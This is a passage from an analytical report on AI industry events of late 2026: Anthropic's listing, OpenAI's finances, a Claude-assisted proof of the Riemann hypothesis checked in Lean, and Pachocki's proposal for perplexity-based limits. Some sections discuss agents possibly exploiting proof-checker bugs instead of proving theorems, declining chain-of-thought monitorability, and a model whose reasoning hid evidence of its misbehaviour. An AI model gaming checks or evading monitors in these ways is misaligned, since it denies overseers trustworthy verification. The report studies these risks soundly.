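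The rules allow a company to publish ordinary information about its products and to argue about AI policy. The risk would come from a post that also served as a sales pitch, for example by claiming that Anthropic was about to pull far ahead of its rivals. Amodei's second essay and Kaplan's reply to Pachocki both appeared within the 25 days, so the listing didn't keep Anthropic out of the argument. Just before ringing the opening bell, Amodei contrasted paying "little attention to safety" with being "obsessed" with it.

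### OpenAI stays private

OpenAI, by contrast, chose to delay going public. Altman said in September that safety made this an "ill-advised moment to go public". By November the company had put off any listing until 2027 and was raising money privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

OpenAI's finances would also have made a listing difficult. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company remained far from profitable. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. 金融界 (2026), in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, noted that the third-quarter figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which would bring the loss to $13.5 billion.

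| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 11% | −109% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion, before share-based pay |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion sought from private investors |

The revenue gap is probably narrower than the table suggests. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The two companies' adjusted margins may also exclude different costs, but such a difference would not close a gap of 120 percentage points.

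In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. An error of that size in an S-1 would have invited lawsuits, so OpenAI may also have had a financial reason to wait. Altman could still have been sincere about the safety reason, and his statement isn't enough to establish which reason decided the matter.

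### Who would gain from a limit

Commentators soon offered financial explanations for Pachocki's call. One was that a limit on all labs would protect a company that was behind. OpenAI had lower sales than Anthropic and far larger losses, so a limit that held both companies at the same level would give it time to catch up. It was already competing on price, and cheaper models would be more attractive if nobody could offer a much better one. A shared limit might also let every lab spend less on training.

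But a limit based on pretraining would first stop the lab with the best pretrained model, released or not, and revenue is a poor guide to which lab that is. OpenAI was also growing at least as fast as Anthropic in the third quarter. If OpenAI expected to take the lead soon, a ceiling would protect Anthropic.

How much a leading AI company would lose by no longer releasing better models depends on whether its competitors stop too. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, or over $9 billion on second-quarter figures, came from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI carried on, much of that revenue could disappear within a year. If everyone stopped, Anthropic could keep most of its customers because they would have nothing newer to switch to. It would mainly lose growth, which it needs to pay for its computing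 contracts.

Google and SpaceX both develop models that compete with Anthropic's, but they also had contracts to supply it with computing power, worth $115 billion and $121 billion respectively by Kahn's count. Google also bought Anthropic shares in the private sale. If a limit reduced Anthropic's need for computing power, both companies would gain time to compete with it but lose revenue from the contracts. The loss might be modest, since Anthropic could use the same machines to serve more customers with existing models.

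A proposal for limits could also help the company making it before any limit took effect, by reassuring investors and regulators. OpenAI was seeking money at a very high valuation while Bonta sued it over the safety of its testing, and a public commitment to caution might have helped with both. It would also have committed OpenAI to little, because Pachocki named neither a level nor a date. But investors who were paying for rapid growth might not have welcomed a limit on the product.

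Each theory fits some of the public facts. Pachocki had argued for a slowdown before either company had third-quarter results, so those results can't explain his general position. They could still have affected how readily OpenAI's leadership supported a specific proposal in November.

The level OpenAI proposes for the first limit would be the best test of the theory that it wanted protection. The theory would look much stronger if Anthropic's next model would reach that level but OpenAI's would not, and much weaker if the limit would stop OpenAI first. To tell which was true, outsiders would need comparable scores for both companies' unreleased models.

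Internal documents would provide more evidence of OpenAI's motive. Drafts of the proposal would show when OpenAI began work on it, and board papers or messages might show whether executives discussed competitors, investors or the lawsuits. Presentations for the private funding round would show whether OpenAI described common limits to investors as an advantage or warned them of a cost. Some of this material could become public through Bonta's case if the court orders OpenAI to hand it over.

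Conduct would be easier to observe than motives. If OpenAI held back a model at real cost while its rivals continued, a wish to look careful would not fully explain the decision, because the essay alone could have served that purpose. Anthropic's listing provides another check, because a public company has to tell investors about changes that could significantly affect its results. If Anthropic accepted a limit that it expected to reduce its growth, the decision should appear in its later filings.

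## 20 November: an Anthropic mathematician and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis

On the morning after Anthropic's first day of trading, Levent Alpöge, one of the company's mathematicians, announced in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. By the next day, Lean's users had confirmed that the proof was correct. Pachocki's essay came out a day later, and Fortune reported that the proof had helped prompt it. Some people who were alarmed by the proof took it as a sign that AI would soon be very good at improving AI. The proof isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a computer can check a proof completely with little computation, and nobody can check most AI research that way.

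### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number t, roughly one number in every ln t is prime, so adding up 1/ln t over all the numbers up to x gives a good estimate of the number of primes below x. For x = 10¹², the true count is 37,607,912,018, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high. The Riemann hypothesis limits how big that error can get.

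The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann arrived at it in 1859 by studying the zeta function. For any s greater than 1, the function is an infinite sum, which Leonhard Euler had shown to equal a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

Because of the product, facts about the function are also facts about primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so form a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to find. There are infinitely many other zeros, called nontrivial, all with a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2 (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

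Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count. A zero with real part a produces a wave that grows about as fast as xᵃ, so the zeros with the largest real parts eventually matter most. If every real part is 1/2, the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of x. For large x it always stays below

√x × ln x / 8π

At x = 10¹² this comes to about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the count. A single zero to the right of the line would eventually produce errors larger than the formula allows.

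Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are similar to the zeta function, and mathematicians use them to count primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7.

### The results that came before

AI systems had been solving well-known problems since the summer, and Alpöge had helped solve several of them. In July he used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

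Anthropic first described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August, when it published a paper by an unreleased research version of Claude. The model did not resolve the hypothesis but made progress on a closely related question about the zeros. It raised a known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic had Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examine the work. The company wrote that it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

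In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his and Alpöge's progress on it, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic says this took 11 days and that Claude worked largely on its own. Andrew Wiles had already published a proof of the theorem in 1995.

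OpenAI then announced 377 results on 6 October. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Under it, the nontrivial zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where the real part is 1, but they need not lie on the middle line. Mathematicians had previously proved only a margin that shrank towards zero as the imaginary part grew. If no zero had a real part above 0.9, for example, the error in the prime count would grow no faster than roughly x^0.9.

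Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof connected old concepts in ways that nobody had noticed, without introducing new ones, and relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had pioneered. Human experts soon worked through the proof, which they hadn't done for other recent AI proofs.

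The rest of the October release was uneven. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts 722 papers in it, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside a title could easily have assumed so.

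### What Alpöge and Claude each did

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alpöge's timeline of the proof, which starts with one of the results OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. OpenAI's published work therefore helped a rival lab reach a bigger result within six weeks.

The proof builds on an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as m zeros, there are at most d/m solutions. The repetition, called multiplicity, makes this limit tight enough to be useful.

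Mathematicians normally use derivatives to produce repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge had noticed two different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. There they tried a chain of "theta lifts", operations from the theory of highly symmetric functions, with each lift supplying one repeat. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians.

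Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted that he had little mastery of some of the theory the proof depends on, and that parts of his timeline paraphrased a summary by Claude that might make no sense. By his account, he picked the approach and recognised the crucial analogy, and Claude did much of the technical work of turning it into a proof. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. But his account is unflattering to him in places, and he had little reason to play down his own part in solving a problem he had dreamed of solving since childhood.

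He released the proof without a paper. Buckmaster texted the note to Scott Armstrong, a mathematical physicist at the Sorbonne, who asked whether there was a Lean verification and then posted a screenshot on Twitter. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's running column on mathematics and AI, reported that Alpöge's attempts to get readable text out of Claude had come to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that number a joke and gave the real length as 60,000 pages. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) links to another of Alpöge's posts that casts doubt on whether he was joking. At a hundred pages a day, 60,000 pages would take about 20 months to read, and 250,000 would take nearly seven years.

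Alpöge had the proof by the night of Sunday 15 November, during Anthropic's roadshow. He asked Amodei about announcing it and learned of a constraint, which he didn't name. The share sale is by far the most likely one, since regulators could have treated the announcement as promotion. He expected people to be cynical about the timing and said they would be wrong. The proof came out on Friday 20 November, too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold its shares. The listing probably delayed the release until then, only two days before Pachocki's essay.

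### How Lean's users checked it

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to be practical by hand. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the steps before it.

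Code written by an AI system can pass Lean's kernel without proving the intended theorem. The Xena post gives the example of a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. An equally small mistake could instead make a statement trivially true, so that a valid proof of it would establish nothing interesting.

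The post sets out four tests, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied all of them by the afternoon of 21 November. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

| Test | How an AI-written proof could fail | Result for Alpöge's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the theorem? | The code states something easier | The statement is Mathlib's own, which experts had vetted |
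| Does the code compile? | Steps are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The code redefines a symbol and makes the theorem trivial | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's |
| Is the proof valid? | The code exploits a bug in Lean | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case for the first test because Mathlib already contained a statement of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement more than a year and a half before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit their argument. Some other theorems need thousands of lines of definitions before anyone can state them in Lean, and an expert has to read them all.

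The size of the code was the main practical difficulty. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the first outsider to compile it, shortly before noon on the day of the release. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran the proof through a second kernel, written independently of Lean's own, which checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This is less of a concern because the kernels check the proof and anyone can repeat the run from his published scripts.

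The last test worried people most in 2026. AI models had become good at finding software bugs, and researchers had recently used them to find several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI agent told to prove a theorem might find and exploit a bug instead because that was less work. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote that he had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Still, he had spent part of his leave building con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That guarantee rests on ordinary set theory, so it also covers a possible flaw in Lean's logic itself. He finished the checker just in time for the Riemann proof.

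Few proofs of any length have been checked so thoroughly. For this one to be wrong, several programs written by different people in different programming languages would have to share the same mistake, and con-leche's own correctness proof would also have to be faulty.

#### Why nobody understood it

None of these checks shows why the hypothesis is true. The kernel checks a brilliant idea in the same way as a routine rearrangement of terms, and the 17 million lines contain far more of the latter. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that the Lean code "doesn't answer it at all". He also found nonsensical statements in Alpöge's note.

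Rubinstein started writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and models from two other companies. By 22 November it was 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. Lean users already knew the inequality was true, but the guide still didn't show readers why.

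On 25 November Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and a more readable version with 300,000 lines. The shorter one passed the same kinds of checks a day later. So most of the original length was padding, as Alpöge had suspected, and a person might eventually be able to read the whole argument. Defector wrote on 2 December that some mathematicians, or at least Fields Medal winners, were starting to understand it.

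#### Masullo's manuscript

Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft of a separate proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford. Vakil described the draft as entirely human work. Brian Conrad had been reading it closely and giving feedback for months. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft before anyone announced it.

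Masullo considers the draft far from ready, according to Mowshowitz. An earlier proof he had worked on had failed, so many number theorists were withholding judgement. If the gaps can be filled, the draft would show that one person could reach the result without AI, which would make the hypothesis look somewhat less like a problem beyond unaided humans. Masullo would still have taken years, compared with six weeks for Alpöge and Claude.

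### What forecasters had expected

Almost nobody outside Anthropic expected the proof. On Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, the estimated date for a resolution was in the 2040s as recently as July and 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters on the site don't keep their predictions up to date, so they probably expected a resolution a little before 2035. That was still years after 2026, even though OpenAI had proved the weaker version six weeks before. Claude also greatly underestimated the chance of a proof within 40 days, putting it at 0.05% and saying any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

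Traders on a prediction market then raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to above 50% within about a week. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low but called the jump an overreaction, because nothing published that week made P versus NP ten times as likely to be settled.

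The missed forecasts show that people had badly underestimated how fast AI was improving at mathematics. They're weaker evidence about other fields, because forecasters may have been wrong either because they underestimated AI in general or because mathematics suits it unusually well. Those two explanations lead to very different expectations for AI research.

### From mathematics to AI research

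Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, preferred the first explanation. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He wrote that making AI better at making AI is one of the things you can test. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody can make a bomb directly from that, but most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes in the early stages, so the company would be much closer to weapons grade than 15% sounds.

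Yudkowsky also pointed out that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis for some thirty years as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. An obvious objection is that a famous problem solved by AI may be one that happened to be easy for it, while hundreds of failures go unreported. His point is a good reply, because a target chosen decades ago can't be the product of selective reporting.

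A warning sign is only useful if it measures the danger, and people probably chose the Riemann hypothesis because it was famous and hard. They had little reason to think that proving it would require the same skills as AI research. The quasi-Riemann proof came from unnoticed connections between known ideas, and Alpöge's note describes an argument that drew on an enormous range of number theory. A model that has read nearly everything has an advantage at that kind of work. AI research may reward such breadth less because labs keep many of their best methods secret, although a lab can show its methods to its own model.

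OpenAI's figures for October directly test the claim about testable work. In the month the company announced hundreds of theorems, its agents failed at three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing inference code. Such code is easy to test, because it either produces the right output or doesn't, and engineers can time how fast it runs. The agents may not have been the models that proved the theorems, and their success rates were rising. Even so, skill at proofs had clearly not yet carried over to all work that has a definite test.

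The bigger difficulty is the computing power that a test takes. Lean's kernel can reject a wrong step almost immediately, so a model can try a huge number of steps and keep the ones that work. Pretraining loss is also a definite test, and researchers can use it to compare two training methods. But they have to train a model with each method first, which takes computing power that the lab could have used for another experiment. Labs save money by trying ideas on small models, but sometimes an idea that helps a small model doesn't help a large one.

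Suppose that one idea in a thousand works. A system searching for a proof can try them all, but a lab with enough computing power for only fifty experiments needs the judgement to pick fifty that probably include the good one. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger if the Riemann proof shows this kind of judgement than if it mainly shows fast searching. Claude's proposal of √X theta lifts looks like judgement, because it was a good guess about an approach nobody had tried. But Alpöge had already chosen the right direction for the work, and that choice is the part that would matter most in a lab with limited computing power.

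AI research also has a less settled goal than proving the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and if it is stated correctly in Lean, Lean will accept only a proof of it. A lab that wants a "better" model has to choose measurements to stand in for quality, and a model can do well on them without improving at the work people care about. METR had the same difficulty with Anthropic's benchmark scores, but its report was still better evidence about AI research than any theorem, because METR studied AI research itself.

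Defector's article suggests that AI will take over deductive fields first and fields that depend on experiment later. Theoretical computer science comes next after pure mathematics because it's deductive too. Physics is safer, since only an experiment can decide between two consistent theories. For example, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed. The article doesn't discuss AI research, which probably belongs between the deductive and experimental fields. It depends on experiments, but the delays that protect a chemistry laboratory from automation are much shorter in an AI lab. The experiments run on computers, so an agent can design one, start it and read the result without waiting for anybody to build equipment.

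Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a different conclusion from the proof. In a 22 November post called "Superintelligence is Arriving", he wrote that AI still lacked practical know-how and working systems, not intelligence, according to The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If so, progress in AI research would depend on how quickly models pick up the unwritten knowledge of the people who train them. Those people often are the models' developers, or work in the same building as them, so AI labs may be among the first workplaces where a lack of that knowledge no longer holds models back.

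Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't establish that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis can take over AI research, but it does show which parts of that research AI is most likely to take over. A lab can tell whether a change to training lowered a model's loss, or whether new code runs faster. It has no comparably definite test of whether a model will behave well in a situation nobody has tried. If AI improves fastest at work with clear tests, it will speed up capabilities research before safety research, unless labs deliberately hold capabilities research back.

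## What Pachocki published on 22 November, and why then

Pachocki published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on Sunday 22 November, two days after Alpöge's proof. He argued that new AI abilities appear mainly when pretraining improves, released OpenAI's pretraining scores, and asked for limits based partly on them. In *Fortune*, Kahn wrote that the essay was partly a response to the proof. The proof may explain the date, but Kahn named no source for this claim, and the reasons Pachocki gave go back to September or earlier. The only November event with a documented link to the essay is OpenAI's own study of chain-of-thought monitoring, which Pachocki helped write and then cited.

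### New abilities from better compression

Pachocki wrote that modern AI can look from the outside like older software, with a separate technique behind each ability. He thinks most of those techniques use intelligence that comes from pretraining, a much simpler process that he describes as training a compressor. If he is right, a lab that wants warning of surprising new abilities should watch how well its models predict text.

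He supports this with OpenAI's history. This table shows the losses that overfeed.news lists from the essay and the perplexities calculated from them.

| Loss | Perplexity | Model or stage | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
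| 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | The next stage | Unknown |

A loss of 0.693, the natural log of 2, falls inside the last range. At that loss, a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and each token takes an average of one bit to store. The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would be as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which suggests why Pachocki expects it to matter, though nothing special has to happen at 0.693 itself.

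The GPT-4 row best illustrates what he means. In September Pachocki recalled that a project called RLSlow had produced results in mid-2023 that convinced OpenAI it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He described this as unlocking an ability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the order of events fits his theory. Pretraining reached a certain level, and within months researchers found they could teach a model to reason.

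The next three years fit it less well. Mowshowitz went through the chart model by model and found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. (GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.)

Pachocki's claim could still be true despite this, because it concerns new and surprising abilities. One could say that OpenAI took those three years to make full use of one such ability. But then the claim becomes hard to test, because any gain without a lower loss can be attributed to better use of existing abilities. A real test would be to predict which ability will appear at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post Mowshowitz reproduces, pointed out that nobody had predicted where on the chart any of these abilities would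 appear.

Pachocki wrote that he didn't know what new abilities the next stage would bring, and that OpenAI might not be testing for them yet. His theory gives labs a reason to expect new abilities at a loss of about 0.7, but doesn't help them decide what to defend against.

Pachocki also preferred perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because, he argued, tests of particular skills quickly lose their usefulness as models improve, whereas perplexity has stayed informative (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*). METR had just had the same problem with Anthropic's saturated benchmarks. OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and had used held-out internal code as the test from GPT-3.5 onwards, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

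### The steep fall in 2026

The loss curve in the essay steepened sharply. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and put the bend in February 2026. Before then, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Afterwards it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would fall by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to the essay, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

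If OpenAI's best model had a loss of 0.76 when the essay came out, its successors would reach 0.70 in April 2027 and 0.68 by the end of May at the 2026 rate. At the earlier rate, they would not reach 0.70 until the summer of 2029. OpenAI may already have had a model with a lower loss, because its chart also included an unreleased model whose loss Mowshowitz put well below that of GPT-6.2, the newest public model. Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out of their calculation, so the 2026 rate doesn't depend on it.

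Raschka welcomed the chart as confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining was still improving, when most attention had been on reinforcement learning. He would have liked the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training. That would show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from more computing power, which matters a great deal in judging whether AI is speeding up the research. The chart instead uses the dates when OpenAI released or evaluated each model, so a model trained early and held back would appear later than the progress it represents.

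There are also some doubts about the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely. GPT-4o also split text into tokens using a vocabulary about twice as large as GPT-4's. A larger vocabulary tends to mean longer tokens and a higher loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse beside GPT-4 than they really were.

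That would make progress before 2026 look too slow and the later acceleration look too large. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokens again. So the loss probably did start falling much faster, but the factor of seven is uncertain. The estimate uses at most 12 models, only some of them from after the bend, and the researchers placed the bend where it best fitted the data.

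### The warning about 2027

Pachocki thought the curve could get even steeper, and wrote that a "similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. He was almost certainly making a comparison with mathematics. In an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on 7 December, he pointed to AI's leaps in mathematics during 2026 as a sign of what recursive self-improvement could do to deep learning, the field that develops neural networks. Faisal (2026) describes the interview in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI*.

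Pachocki warns of a loop in which models that can find new proofs also find better ways to pretrain their successors. The straight-line projection to April 2027 leaves this out. If such a loop took hold, labs would reach a loss of 0.70 sooner than projected and might pass 0.68 with little time to study what had changed.

His language became more urgent between the essay and the interview. In the essay he called the avalanche "conceivable"; in the interview two weeks later he wanted the field to "seriously grapple with the possibility" of pretraining breakthroughs within months. He didn't put a probability on either. According to The Rupture Brief, he also said in the interview that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research programme. He was therefore warning about a loop that he thought might soon start. One obstacle to that loop is that testing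 a new training method takes far more computing power than checking a proof.

### What he proposed, and what he left open

In the central paragraph, which Davidmanheim reproduces in full, Pachocki makes two requests with different timing. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and on how to attack one another's safety cases, the arguments a lab makes that a model is safe enough to use. He wants these norms ready by the time anyone first uses such a model. First use can come well before release, which matters because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never released as an OpenAI product.

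The other request is for common limits. Pachocki gives losses of 0.68 to 0.70 only as the range in which he expects new abilities, not as the first limit. Lower losses mean better models, so a limit at 0.72 would stop labs before they reached that range. If the limit were 0.65, labs could pass through the range, and the evaluation norms would be the only safeguard he had proposed for it.

Besides the missing threshold and starting date, Abu-Fadel noted that Pachocki did not define the safety milestone or give anyone a role in checking compliance. Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, is also very open to interpretation. A lab might build a tool that reads a model's internal activity and catches 90% of the bad behaviour in its tests. That lab would have the most to gain from calling the tool a successor, and Pachocki named nobody else to judge whether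 it was one.

On the same day, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied to critics that this was not a specific proposal. That is a fair defence of the missing threshold, because an exact figure would have been a score on OpenAI's private code, which no other lab could use before they had all agreed on a test. It is a weaker defence of the other gaps, because Pachocki could have suggested who should judge the milestone, or how well a new monitor should work, without waiting for a common test.

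He and OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses in the measure:

- The held-out test set is small, so peculiarities of a few files could affect the scores.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, so the measure misses what a model gains by thinking before it answers.
- A loss does not reveal which new abilities a model will have.
- Perplexity is not enough by itself. The limits would rest on it "and other measurements", which Pachocki does not specify in the passage proposing them.

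The small test set is probably the least serious of these. Every model on the chart was tested on the same files, so an unusual file would affect all the scores to some extent, and the differences between models are more reliable than the scores themselves. OpenAI could also fix the problem by adding more code, though that would not make the score reflect reasoning.

### OpenAI's study of monitoring

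Pachocki expected the tools for checking models to get worse over the same range of losses, and linked to a study OpenAI had published on 10 November. In it, Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and colleagues used an existing definition of monitorability: how far people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's safety cases depend heavily on monitorability, because a lab that can't tell what its agents are trying to do has a much harder time arguing that they are safe.

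Besides lower perplexity, the researchers found that reinforcement learning, model-generated data and some changes to a model's architecture weaken monitoring. The architectural changes do so by improving the model's reasoning without a written chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times and so can do more work before it writes each token. A lab could therefore keep its loss fixed and still end up with a model that is harder to monitor, which gave Pachocki good reason to ask for other measurements alongside perplexity.

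draganover also collected evidence that models with lower pretraining perplexity were consistently better at working without written reasoning. The correlation is strong, but models with lower losses also tend to be newer and to differ in other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of perplexity.

OpenAI knew about the problem before November. *astra is hard to monitor*, a September post on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The post found no promising backup plan, though OpenAI was increasing its investment in other methods.

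The November study linked that decline to perplexity, a number labs already tracked. In September Pachocki had wanted shared safety bars but proposed no measure for them. By 10 November he and his colleagues had evidence that perplexity was related to the failure he worried about most, and twelve days later he proposed limits based partly on it. This is the best available explanation of why he chose perplexity and why the proposal came in the second essay of the autumn instead of the first. It doesn't explain why he published on 22 November in particular. As a co-author he knew the results before OpenAI published them, and his citation shows that he relied on the study, not that its release led him to write.

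### Pachocki's own reasons for publishing

Pachocki wrote that the decision to release the figures "took some consideration", because competitors would get a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. He thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. He announced the essay on X in a post that Stanciuc reproduces, saying OpenAI was being more open about its progress "for the sake of moving toward shared safety bars".

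Both explanations go back to September, when Pachocki used the term "safety bars" in *An Alien Mind* and Amodei wrote the essay on pacing that Pachocki linked to in November. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reported at the time that Pachocki also wanted governments to make coordination on AI development a priority.

His concern was older still. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* that on the night of the RLSlow results in 2023, he and a colleague stayed at the office, thinking about the prospect of machines meaningfully smarter than themselves and wondering how to alert people. He wrote this account three years later in an essay meant to persuade, but it is consistent with OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026.

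But a reason that had held since September can't explain why the essay appeared on 22 November rather than a month earlier or later. The possible explanations for the date are the events that happened shortly before it.

| Event | Days before the essay | What Pachocki said | What journalists reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on Anthropic | 17 | No stated link | It alarmed researchers |
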